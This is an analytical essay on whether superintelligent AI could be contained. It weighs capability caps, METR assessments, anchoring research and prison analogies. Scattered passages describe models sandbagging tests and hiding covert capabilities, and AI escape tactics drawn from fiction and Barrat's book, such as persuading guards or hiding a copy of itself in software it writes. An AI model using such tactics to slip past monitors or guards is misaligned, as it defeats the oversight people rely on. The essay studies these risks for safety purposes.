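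A limit on loss could miss much of the progress in AI. Mowshowitz points out that the losses of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer. If companies had agreed in 2023 to keep their models' losses near GPT-4's, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement.

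Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect in open-weight models. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best of these models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, especially since companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it left open. Halving the speed would double the length of the near-human period, which would greatly help people using it to test models, but the gap would keep growing.

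Part of this criticism applies to limits based on perplexity alone, whereas Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would also like companies to use other measurements, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, and he raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The two men disagree less than their exchange over perplexity suggests. Both accept that companies should slow down at some level of capability, though neither has said what that level is.

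### How long the near-human period lasts

People who doubt containment can accept all three arguments and reply that the near-human period may be too short to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the best outside estimate so far of one leading company's pace. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If models would have taken two years to pass through the near-human range at the old pace, they would take one at the new pace, and less if the pace kept rising.

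METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, so the pace may well keep rising. This is a problem for the near-human argument, which recommends putting contained systems to work while they are still manageable. Some of that work may go into checking future models, but some goes into building them, which leaves less time for checking. The plan's success then depends on how a company divides its AI's effort between the two, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to favor building.

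The estimate is uncertain. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also doesn't necessarily mean equally fast progress in deceiving a guard.

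Pachocki had already warned about the pace in a September essay, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He and the doubters agree that the period could end before people are ready. He hopes companies will lengthen it by choosing to slow down, and the strength of the doubters' reply depends largely on whether companies do so.

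### Whether anyone would notice it ending

A judgment that stops holding at a certain level of capability protects people only if they notice when a system reaches that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time, and it thought the August report understated how much research had accelerated.

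METR published that review 113 days after July 15. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the earlier rate, they improved as much in those 113 days as they previously would have in more than seven months. A review that takes that long can't establish whether containment is adequate for the current models.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either kind of evidence. A threshold that forecasts can trigger is a sensible answer to slow reviews because it lets a developer act before measurements are complete, though the developer also makes the forecast.

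Tests can also stop being informative just when people need them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated: models now score so close to the maximum that a better model would hardly score higher. Two models could therefore get the same result even if one is slightly past the level being tested for and the other is far past it.

A system might also conceal what it can do. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model can tell it is being tested, it can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability but can't rule one out.

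### What would show that the level had been passed

A developer who relies on the human-level assumption should write down in advance what evidence would show that it no longer holds. The ability to evade monitoring, one of the measures Kaplan proposes, bears most directly on containment. The developer could tell a model to get a forbidden but harmless action past the monitors, and ask skilled people to try the same. The assumption would still roughly hold for that ability if the model succeeded about as often as the people did, but it would be false if the model regularly succeeded where they failed. METR has already attacked the monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic to find their weaknesses, and similar exercises could provide the human success rate.

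The overseers need testing too. A developer could plant known flaws in the AI's submitted work and count how many the reviewers find. If they found fewer as the models improved, the work would be becoming too hard for them to check, even if no model had yet tried to deceive anyone. Reviewers who approve code or proofs they can't follow are relying on the system's good behavior, which containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

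The developer also has to decide what to do when a test saturates. It would be safer to stop assuming that its models are near human level as soon as it can no longer show that they are below the limit. A saturated test would then end the assumption until someone makes a harder test. If the developer instead kept the assumption until somebody disproved it, it would keep it longest where the tests were worst.

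A single score can't show whether a model is within the limit, because AI systems don't reach human level at everything at once. A model may surpass professional mathematicians while it is still poor at keeping up a lie for a week. The limit should therefore cover the specific abilities that matter for escape, such as finding flaws in software, persuading people and hiding its intentions. A model that exceeds the limit on any one of these may not need the others, unless some part of the containment, such as a very narrow communication channel, works no matter how capable the model is.

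## What experiments on anchoring and scope insensitivity support

The diagnosis is a claim about how people make estimates, so experiments could test it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly shown that a starting point can pull an estimate toward it, and that people often respond weakly to enormous differences in quantity. Most of these experiments involved distances, populations and prices. Using them to explain trust in a sealed computer requires assuming that people judge the abilities of an imagined mind in much the same way.

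### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the best-known anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Offering money for accurate answers didn't shrink the difference.

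The starting numbers were 55 points apart and the answers 20 points apart, so about 36 percent of the gap carried over into the answers. Suppose the same share carried over when two groups judged whether a box would hold the same AI. If one group started from a 0.95 chance that it would hold and the other from 0.05, their final estimates would be about 0.33 apart. That is a large disagreement, but it wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

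Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested thirteen psychological findings again with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the strongest. They used four questions from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman rather than the wheel. They told each participant that the true figure was above some low number or below some high one, then asked for an estimate.

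| Quantity | Low and high starting numbers | Mean answers | Share of the gap carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 47% |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3 million | 41% |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2,000 and 45,500 feet | 11,800 and 34,500 feet | 52% |
| San Francisco to New York | 1,500 and 6,000 miles | 2,850 and 3,990 miles | 25% |

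The anchoring effect was weakest for the distance across the United States, which participants probably knew more about than the daily number of births. Four questions are too few to establish a pattern, but if people anchor more when they know less, anchors should easily shift estimates about a superintelligence, because nobody has observed one.

Some of this pull is reasonable. A person who has no idea of Everest's height learns something from hearing that it is below 45,500 feet. A human prisoner is also an informative starting point for thinking about a machine that learned from human writing, so a judgment isn't wrong just because it stays near the human case.

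The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results. On average, high and low anchors produce answers 0.825 standard deviations apart, so the average person given a high anchor gives a higher number than about 80 percent of people given a low one. The effect stays large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. However, it is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or a different kind of quantity from the answer.

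The wheel is therefore a poor guide to when anchoring is strong. Anchoring also looks weaker in studies of prices. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. The anchor had no detectable effect on prices in two experiments where researchers produced it by rolling dice in front of participants.

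The weak effect of random anchors does little to undermine the diagnosis, because people don't choose a human prisoner as their comparison at random. The limited effect of anchors that measure something else could matter more. A person who first estimates a 0.95 chance of holding a human, and then adjusts that figure for an AI, has an anchor on the right scale. But many people who trust a box have probably never made the first estimate. They have a vague image of a man in a cell, and experiments with numerical anchors provide little evidence about how strongly such an image affects a probability estimate.

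### Estimates that start too low

Another experiment in the 1974 paper resembles the diagnosis more closely. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

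The experimenters didn't supply an anchor. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, which gave the ascending group a lower starting point. Both groups' estimates were far too low, the ascending group's by a factor of 79 and the other's by a factor of 18. Someone who thinks about superintelligence may likewise start from familiar minds and extrapolate. If advantages in speed, knowledge and skill multiply each other, their estimate of its abilities would be much too low. However, whether these advantages multiply is disputed, and people who think seriously about AI have more time than the five seconds the students had.

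Anchoring could also make people overestimate how secure an AI's containment is, even if they don't picture any particular adversary. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, which has a 48 percent chance, over a single draw with a 50 percent chance. They also preferred that single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance.

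Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. They conclude that people tend to underestimate how often complex systems fail. A box with seven independent ways out, each with a 90 percent chance of staying closed, has only a 48 percent chance of holding. People could therefore be too confident in the box even if they judged the AI's abilities correctly. This would be a good reason to trust boxes less, but it competes with anchoring on human-level adversaries as an explanation of why people trust them.

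### What people will pay for birds

The standard example of scope insensitivity is a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to two shopping malls how much they would pay to have the ponds covered. Separate groups heard that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. The median in every group was $25.

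Each group had fewer than 300 people, and their answers ranged from $0 to more than $1,000. The $8 difference between what people would pay to save the smallest and largest numbers of birds has a margin of error of about $29 either way. The survey is therefore compatible with people paying anywhere from nothing extra to about 45 percent more for a hundred times as many birds. It rules out anything close to a hundredfold increase, but it can't show that people ignore quantity completely.

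In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson defends surveys of this kind, which ask people to value things that have no market price. He accepts that a survey can produce scope insensitivity but blames poor design. For instance, respondents may doubt that their money would achieve the result, or treat a small project as a symbol of a larger one. He also points out that Desvousges and other critics had testified for oil and chemical companies. He counts more than thirty tests that used separate groups of respondents, in answer to a claim that few proper tests existed outside the critics' own work.

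Carson also reexamined a famous example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one small area. When Carson measured Kahneman's published graph, he found that they would pay about 50 percent more. Nobody had published a statistical test of the original claim.

The two camps never settled how much more people ought to pay. Carson argues that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size. Nearly two decades later, in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) were still responding to Desvousges and two co-authors on this question.

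The experiments better support the view that people respond to quantity, but weakly. Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites a survey about a risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the researchers raised the stated number of deaths by a factor of about 600, the amount people would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If each tenfold increase in deaths raised the payment by the same percentage, that percentage was about 65.

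Whether scope insensitivity affects judgments about AI containment depends on what causes it. Yudkowsky gives three explanations. People may pay enough to feel they have done good, an amount that doesn't depend on how many birds they save. They may have a fixed sum in mind for the environment and offer it whenever someone asks. Or they may picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and respond to that image, hardly noticing the number of birds.

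Only the last of these explanations gives any reason to expect the same error about AI. A person asked whether a box would contain an AI isn't deciding how much to give to charity. But they might picture one prisoner at a keyboard and respond to that image, however fast the AI is said to be. Yudkowsky calls this image-based explanation the most widely accepted, which supports the diagnosis, although the researchers who proposed it were explaining how people value things.

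### Judging other minds and one's own resistance

Research on how people understand each other comes closer to the diagnosis. In 2004 Nicholas Epley and three colleagues proposed that people work out what someone else perceives by starting from their own view and adjusting it in steps until the answer seems plausible. In their experiments, participants' estimates of what others would perceive stayed close to what they perceived themselves. Participants took longer to say that another person would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. This self-centred bias grew when they had to hurry and shrank when accurate answers earned a reward.

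If people judge a boxed AI this way, they start from themselves. They would ask what they would try if they were locked in, find nothing very promising, and adjust upward a little because the machine is smarter. That is close to the diagnosis, except that the imagined prisoner is an ordinary person rather than a master criminal. But Epley's participants were judging other people, and people may not judge a computer the same way. The "ghost in a box" that Yudkowsky thinks his readers imagine has none of their own resourcefulness.

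A gatekeeper also has to predict his own behavior. In 2002 Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues reported on training that taught people to resist advertisements featuring bogus authorities. The training worked best when the researchers first made participants see that such advertisements could fool them personally. Until then, many wrongly believed they were invulnerable.

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), the cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang describe a similar error called restraint bias, in which people overestimate their control over their impulses. In one experiment, smokers who overestimated their self-control exposed themselves to more temptation and then smoked more. Davies and Roy-Stang looked for remedies and found none.

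These findings apply directly to the man who says he can always refuse. If he is mistaken, he is overrating himself, whatever opponent he pictures. He may still be right about his own case, because a gatekeeper, unlike a smoker who wants a cigarette, may not want to release anything, and one flat rule is easier to keep than a general resolution to be sceptical of advertising.

### Whether the findings carry over to boxes

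In a review, Davies and Roy-Stang apply more than a dozen biases to AI safety and, for most of them, suggest how to test for an effect on judgments about AI. To illustrate anchoring, they imagine asking a person whether AI that exceeds the average human at nearly everything will arrive before 2050. The person says no and then guesses 2081, but would have said 2200 if nobody had mentioned 2050. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest checking whether real forecasts, including those of experts, shift in this way. A positive result would be evidence of anchoring in judgments about AI, but only in judgments about when it will arrive.

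The diagnosis also assumes that people start from a human adversary and stop adjusting too early. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this adjustment mechanism in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered studies with 898 people. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor, but they did not in any of the four studies.

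In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints of about half or twice the true figure. The high hints raised their estimates by almost 1,570 kilometres on average. Half the participants had about two minutes for the task and finished in less than half the time the others took, but the anchors didn't affect them significantly more. This wasn't a severe test of time pressure, because the hurried group reported feeling hardly more hurried than the rest. In two of the other studies, there was no anchoring effect. Participants in those studies marked a visual scale or chose between two answers instead of typing a number, as is usual.

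Röseler and colleagues would discard the current adjustment model, though they still think some model of adjustment is the most promising explanation. Their conclusion conflicts with Epley's finding that hurry makes people more self-centred, unless people use different processes to judge other minds and to answer questions about rivers. A cautious supporter of the diagnosis could drop the mechanism and claim only that judgments about AI end up too close to the human case. That claim is harder to refute, but it no longer explains why people make the mistake or what would stop them.

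Flood plains may be a better comparison than any laboratory experiment. Yudkowsky's chapter cites a 1962 study by Robert Kates, which suggested that people refuse even heavily subsidized flood insurance because they seem to treat the worst flood they have recently experienced as an upper limit on what they need to worry about. People who have only guarded other people could make the same mistake about a more capable AI, by treating the most capable prisoner they have known as the limit. However, engineers can show residents records of larger floods, whereas nobody has a record of what happens when a superintelligence is contained.

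### Anchoring on the machines of fiction

High anchors bias estimates as well as low ones, so critics of boxing may be anchoring too. A critic who starts from the nearly omnipotent machines of science fiction, which no box could hold, may not raise their estimate of a box's chances enough to account for the limits of real hardware. Knowing that these machines are fictional may not prevent the bias. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which people considered either 1215 or 1905 before estimating when Einstein first visited the United States. The absurd year influenced their answers as much as the plausible one.

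He calls this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence". His example is journalists who mention the *Terminator* films in stories about AI. They know the films are fiction, but they seem to recall them as something that happened once and could happen again. But someone who starts from those films when judging whether a box will hold an AI may imagine something more like a human prisoner than a god. The heroes of a film need an enemy they can fight, so its machines tend to lose to determined people with guns.

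In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky admits that his own picture of high intelligence also comes from fiction. Besides the planet-sized brain, it includes the Elders of Arisia from E. E. Smith's space novels and Douglas Adams's computer Deep Thought, which deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone can connect its data banks. He thinks such reading is still useful, because someone who has never encountered other worlds in fiction may be unable to imagine any but the present one. But he warns that if you imagine what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking".

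That warning weakens both sides' pictures, since neither has observed a superintelligence. The critic may be right that the AI would get out, but a vivid picture of an AI that always wins is no better as evidence than an equally vivid picture of the opposite.

Yudkowsky also warns against using knowledge of biases only on opponents. He describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students who knew the most about politics were more prone to bias, because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked. A critic who learns about anchoring but looks for it only in people who trust AI boxes has gained another way to dismiss them.

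### What helps and what doesn't

Davies and Roy-Stang say that awareness alone is not an effective remedy for anchoring, and Yudkowsky reports that instructions to avoid it make little or no difference. People influenced by an anchor usually deny it, so someone's claim that they never pictured a human prisoner is weak evidence, as is a critic's accusation that they did.

Arguing against the anchor works better. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment by Bradley Adame in which people were less anchored after training that had them list several reasons why the anchor was irrelevant to the answer. A supporter of boxing could write down why a human prisoner's failure to escape is weak evidence about an AI, for example because a human gets tired and can't run a thousand copies of himself. A critic could do the same for the superminds of fiction, which win because an author wanted them to.

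*Anchoring and Adjustment* recommends discarding an implausible first guess and starting again, and also thinking of an anchor in the opposite direction. For an AI box, this would mean estimating twice the probability that the box holds, starting once from a prisoner who surely fails to escape and once from one who surely succeeds. If the results are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimate depends mostly on the starting point.

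Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, and Yudkowsky repeated this in 2008, but the later *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller effects when people have an incentive to be right. This remedy would be hard to use for judgments about superintelligence, because nobody can reward accurate answers until it is too late for them to matter.

A person who judges a boxed AI by how much it resembles a typical prisoner is using the representativeness heuristic, which means judging a case by its likeness to a familiar type. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a study of operations managers in which a definition and an example were enough to reduce errors of this kind. If people trust boxes because of a stereotype rather than a numerical anchor, pointing out the error might help.

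### An experiment that would test the diagnosis

A direct test could begin with a box whose security the researchers can calculate. Suppose only a twelve-digit code keeps a prisoner inside, and he can try one code per second for a year. He gets through about 32 million of the trillion possible codes, so the probability that the box holds is 0.99997. Against a prisoner a thousand times as fast, it is about 0.97. A prisoner a million times as fast is certain to escape, because he can try every code within twelve days.

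The researchers would ask separate groups about each speed and give them half a minute to answer without a calculator. If people gave the fastest prisoner nearly the same chance as the slowest, they would be making the error the diagnosis describes. The researchers could also measure the error, which nobody can do for a superintelligence.

New participants would then read about a sealed computer with one text channel and a gatekeeper who can release the AI inside. They would all estimate the chance that the box holds for a year against the same superintelligence. Before answering, a third of them would read a short story about a human prisoner arguing with his guard, and another third would read the same story with an almost omnipotent machine as the prisoner. The rest would read no story. Both stories would be labeled as fiction and would end before anyone escaped or gave up, so they would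 contain no evidence about how well boxes work.

The diagnosis predicts that people who read nothing would answer much like those who read about the human, because they had already pictured one. It also predicts that both groups would trust the box more than people who read about the machine. If people who read nothing instead answered like those who read about the machine, their usual picture would come from fiction and the diagnosis would be wrong about them. If all three groups answered alike, the picture probably wouldn't matter much, and trust in boxes would need another explanation.

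An experiment with about 25 people in each group would probably detect an effect as large as the average in the anchoring literature. A short story may well have a weaker effect, and researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They should compare groups rather than rank individuals, because most measures of a person's susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable.

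Finally, half of each group would read a warning about anchoring, and the other half would list reasons why the prisoner they had pictured was unlike the AI in the question. Everyone would then estimate again. The researchers should recruit both people who distrust AI containment and people who trust it. If listing reasons raised the critics' estimates more than it lowered the supporters', then the critics had relied more on the prisoner they had pictured.

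## What comparisons with chimpanzees, ants and small children can show

Some writers try to stop readers from picturing a contained AI as a human prisoner. They ask the reader to imagine being held in a cell guarded by mice or five-year-olds, where the reader represents the AI and the guards represent people. Most of these comparisons assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with plenty of room above humans.

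### Where Einstein belongs

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a scale of intelligence he draws in lectures. The mouse, the chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the two humans close together because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks a chimp couldn't tell the difference between them. People usually think of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein, because humans are the only minds they deal with socially.

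Carl Shulman noticed that some academics who discuss enhanced humans seem to use another scale. It runs in even steps from the mouse through the chimp, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and the "transhuman" to Einstein. Because it places the transhuman below Einstein, this scale hardly extends beyond the human range. If Shulman was right, these academics were making the mistake that the diagnosis describes, but he was only giving his impression of how they talked.

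At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right" of his diagram. Yudkowsky blamed a "cultural gap", since he had grown up reading about planet-sized minds. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias had a better explanation, that the two men might be measuring different things. Anna Salamon distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Humans are much closer to each other than to chimps in design effort, because the genetic differences between the species took far longer to evolve. She thought this was less obvious for accomplishment.

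Suppose a chimp can solve 10 problems from some large set, the village idiot 1,000 and Einstein 100,000. On a scale that counts problems, Einstein is a hundred times as far from the village idiot as the village idiot is from the chimp. On a scale where each step means ten times as many problems, the two distances are equal. Nobody knows the real figures, and anatomy doesn't help to choose between the scales. Mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as one commenter who meant to support Yudkowsky pointed out, so judging by shared brain structures would place a mouse next to Einstein.

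Yudkowsky accepted Salamon's distinction but doubted that the two scales would diverge much. He wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments, since a clone of Einstein in an asylum would look less intelligent if judged only by his achievements. He also imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to shift the range of intelligence downward. He thought the next generation would still have physicists, and that some of them would be people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. If those people could do the physics, that would suggest that human abilities lie close together, but Hofstadter's side would dispute that they could.

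The width of the human range of intelligence affects what prisons can show about AI containment, because prisons have held people from across that range. If the range is as wide as Hofstadter thought, and prisons hold their cleverest inmates about as well as the rest, then good containment can keep working across a large difference in intelligence. If the range is as narrow as Yudkowsky thinks, the record of prisons is evidence about only a small part of the scale of intelligence.

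### Mice, five-year-olds and ants

James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), asks the reader to imagine waking up in "a prison guarded by mice" and being able to talk to them. You could offer the mice a recipe for cheese torte, a fortune in mouse money, a much longer life, or protection from whatever machine the cats are building. The last offer is the cleverest because it makes the mice afraid to keep you locked up.

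The AI in Barrat's story improves its own intelligence by 3 percent every few minutes and within two days is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. That would take about 234 rounds of improvement, or about one every twelve minutes. The arithmetic works, but Barrat doesn't explain what "a thousand times more intelligent" means or why every round should bring the same gain.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) compares a confined AI to an adult imprisoned by small children. A disease has killed everybody over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, so you must first teach them to read and then give them written instructions. Tegmark bets that you would try to escape even if you shared their goal, because their precautions slow you down.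 You might break out of the cell, sweet-talk a guard, or ask for a fishing rod to teach the children to fish and then use it to lift the keys from a sleeping guard. Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?* repeats from *The Guardian* a harsher version by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in which the five-year-olds who built the prison are also blind.

Other comparisons concern power in general. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both use the example of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on anything gorillas do. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem".

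Another computer scientist, Vincent Conitzer, asks in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) how ants could direct humans devoted to serving them. He answers with a series of imaginary memoirs. In one, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed more of them on vast farms and release them beside the ant colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In another, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information, like a boxed AI that only answers questions. They learn to tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a fungus.

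Conitzer assumes that the humans obey such rules and asks how much good those humans could do. His ants therefore illustrate a drawback of boxing rather than a way for an AI to escape. As the gap between the AI and its guards widens, the guards can understand less of the help that the AI could give them.

### The argument in steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the comparison with chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". To reach a conclusion about boxes, it needs five premises:

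1. Humans have great power over chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have almost none over humans.
2. Humans have this power mainly because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.
4. A gap of that size would give the AI the same kind of power over humans.
5. Anything with that much power over its guards could get out of a box they had built.

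Carlsmith concludes that people should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees would have been wise to think twice before building humans. This is a more modest claim than that people could not contain a superintelligence. Greater general power may not enable an agent to escape. A human at the bottom of a deep pit with smooth walls will stay there, even if a much less intelligent creature dug it. Zoo animals sometimes escape from far more intelligent keepers because someone has left a gate open.

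Tegmark's cell is the closest of these comparisons to a real AI box:

| | Children guarding an adult | People guarding an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the cage | Perhaps the children | Engineers, who can test it first |
| Who understands whom | The adult understands the children far better than they understand the adult | The AI has learned from human writing, while people understand its workings only in part |
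| Who controls resources | The children hold the keys but need the adult to teach them to grow food | People control the power and hardware and want the AI's work, but they can live without it |
| Who shaped the prisoner | Nobody in the story | Developers, who can retrain it or restart it from an earlier copy |
| How large the gap is | Large, and on nearly every ability | Unknown, and different for each ability |

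People are in a better position than the children in most of these respects. They can also rerun the same situation with a fresh copy of the AI, so they can learn from a failed escape that the new copy doesn't remember. The main exception is understanding, where developers may be little better off than the children.

The comparison is also misleading because Tegmark and Barrat widen the intelligence gap by making the guards less intelligent, whereas developers would widen it by making the prisoner more intelligent. Real mice would not release anyone in exchange for a recipe, so Barrat has to give his mice language, money and a foreign policy. A commenter on *The AI-box for hunter-gatherers* makes a similar point about cats and screaming toddlers, which are hard to control even for much cleverer people. He doubts that anyone would feel sure of talking a cranky toddler into releasing them,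 yet he thinks a con artist with no academic credentials could take his money. Persuasion works only on a guard who can understand the prisoner's offer, so although human guards would build a much better cell than mice would, they would also be easier to persuade.

### Brains or culture

Greater intelligence may not be the reason humans dominate chimpanzees. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans have also had much the same brains for around a hundred thousand years, and for most of that time they built nothing like Tokyo, one of Carlsmith's examples of human power. Over that period, they accumulated knowledge by learning from one another.

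The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) argues that humans depend on techniques that built up over generations as people learned from each other, often without anyone intending it. He imagines a contest in which a group of coworkers and a troop of capuchin monkeys parachute into a remote African forest without equipment, and the team with more survivors after a year wins. The monkeys seem more likely to win, even though capuchins come from the Americas and would not know the forest either. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, also credits much of humanity's rise to shared innovations rather than to cleverer individuals.

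One reply is that AI starts with human culture, because developers train it on a large part of what people have written. Carlsmith adds that non-human agents could also form groups and make their own technology. Culture also helps only a mind that can learn from it, so giving a chimpanzee access to books would not make it an engineer.

These replies are good reasons not to dismiss the danger of AI in general, but they are weaker reasons to doubt a box. People turned knowledge into power with their hands, their tools and other people's help, and an AI in a strict box has none of these. It is like a castaway in Henrich's forest who has memorized every survival manual but can't move and must ask the monkeys to fetch things. He has an advantage over his colleagues, but how much he can do with it depends on what the monkeys will fetch.

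### Who made whom

Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference, that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI and how much power they give it. Conitzer likewise calls his own ant analogy "very much broken" as a guide to how such a situation could arise, because humans and ants both evolved, while people create AI.

An AI's makers can't count on its loyalty, however. Barrat asks how you would feel about mice if you discovered that they had created you, and he doesn't expect you to adore them. Tegmark's real example is that people evolved a desire for sex because it spreads their genes, yet many who understand this use birth control.

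But developers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they have produced and change their plan. They may not be able to do this well enough, and Carlsmith finds the parallels between evolution and current methods of training AI "somewhat sobering". Tegmark's example is a good argument against trusting an AI just because people made it, but a weaker one against containment, which is meant for an AI whose loyalty is in doubt.

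Makers can also choose the prisoner's surroundings, which helps most when they know what the prisoner could do with each object. Tegmark's children refuse to bring power tools they don't understand into the cell, but they hand over the fishing rod because they think it's familiar. Barrat describes a similar trick, in which an AI hides a compressed copy of itself in software it writes for its makers. Guards who are far less capable than the prisoner will misjudge more of what passes in and out, but they can still unplug a network cable without understanding every trick.

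### Whether extra intelligence keeps paying

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject ranking species by intelligence. They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale across species, in a passage that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and responds to. They also argue that power is what matters, and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment".

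They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. At many others, they think people already come close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because the world itself is unpredictable. Their two examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

Forecasters often measure their accuracy by squared error. Suppose that, given all the available information, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. The expected error of a forecaster who gives her a probability p is

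(p − 0.7)² + 0.21

A good human forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected error of 0.22. A perfect forecaster has an expected error of 0.21, so even unlimited intelligence would reduce the error by less than 5 percent. Chess has no such limit on improvement, which is one reason machines could become so much better than human players.

The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. The fastest human runs at about 25 miles an hour, far below the physical limit, the speed of light. The best human forecasts have also improved repeatedly, from those of pundits in the early 1980s to those of trained teams using simple statistical tools.

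Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them. They think human ability depends on tools rather than biology, and they expect people to use AI to improve their own forecasts. They also agree that the smallest possible error changes when better data, such as better polls, become available. If new data raised the candidate's chance to 95 percent, that error would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. An AI would then have no lead over people who had the same data and equally good tools. For guards, however, those tools would include other AI systems, so this is reassuring only if the guards can trust those systems.

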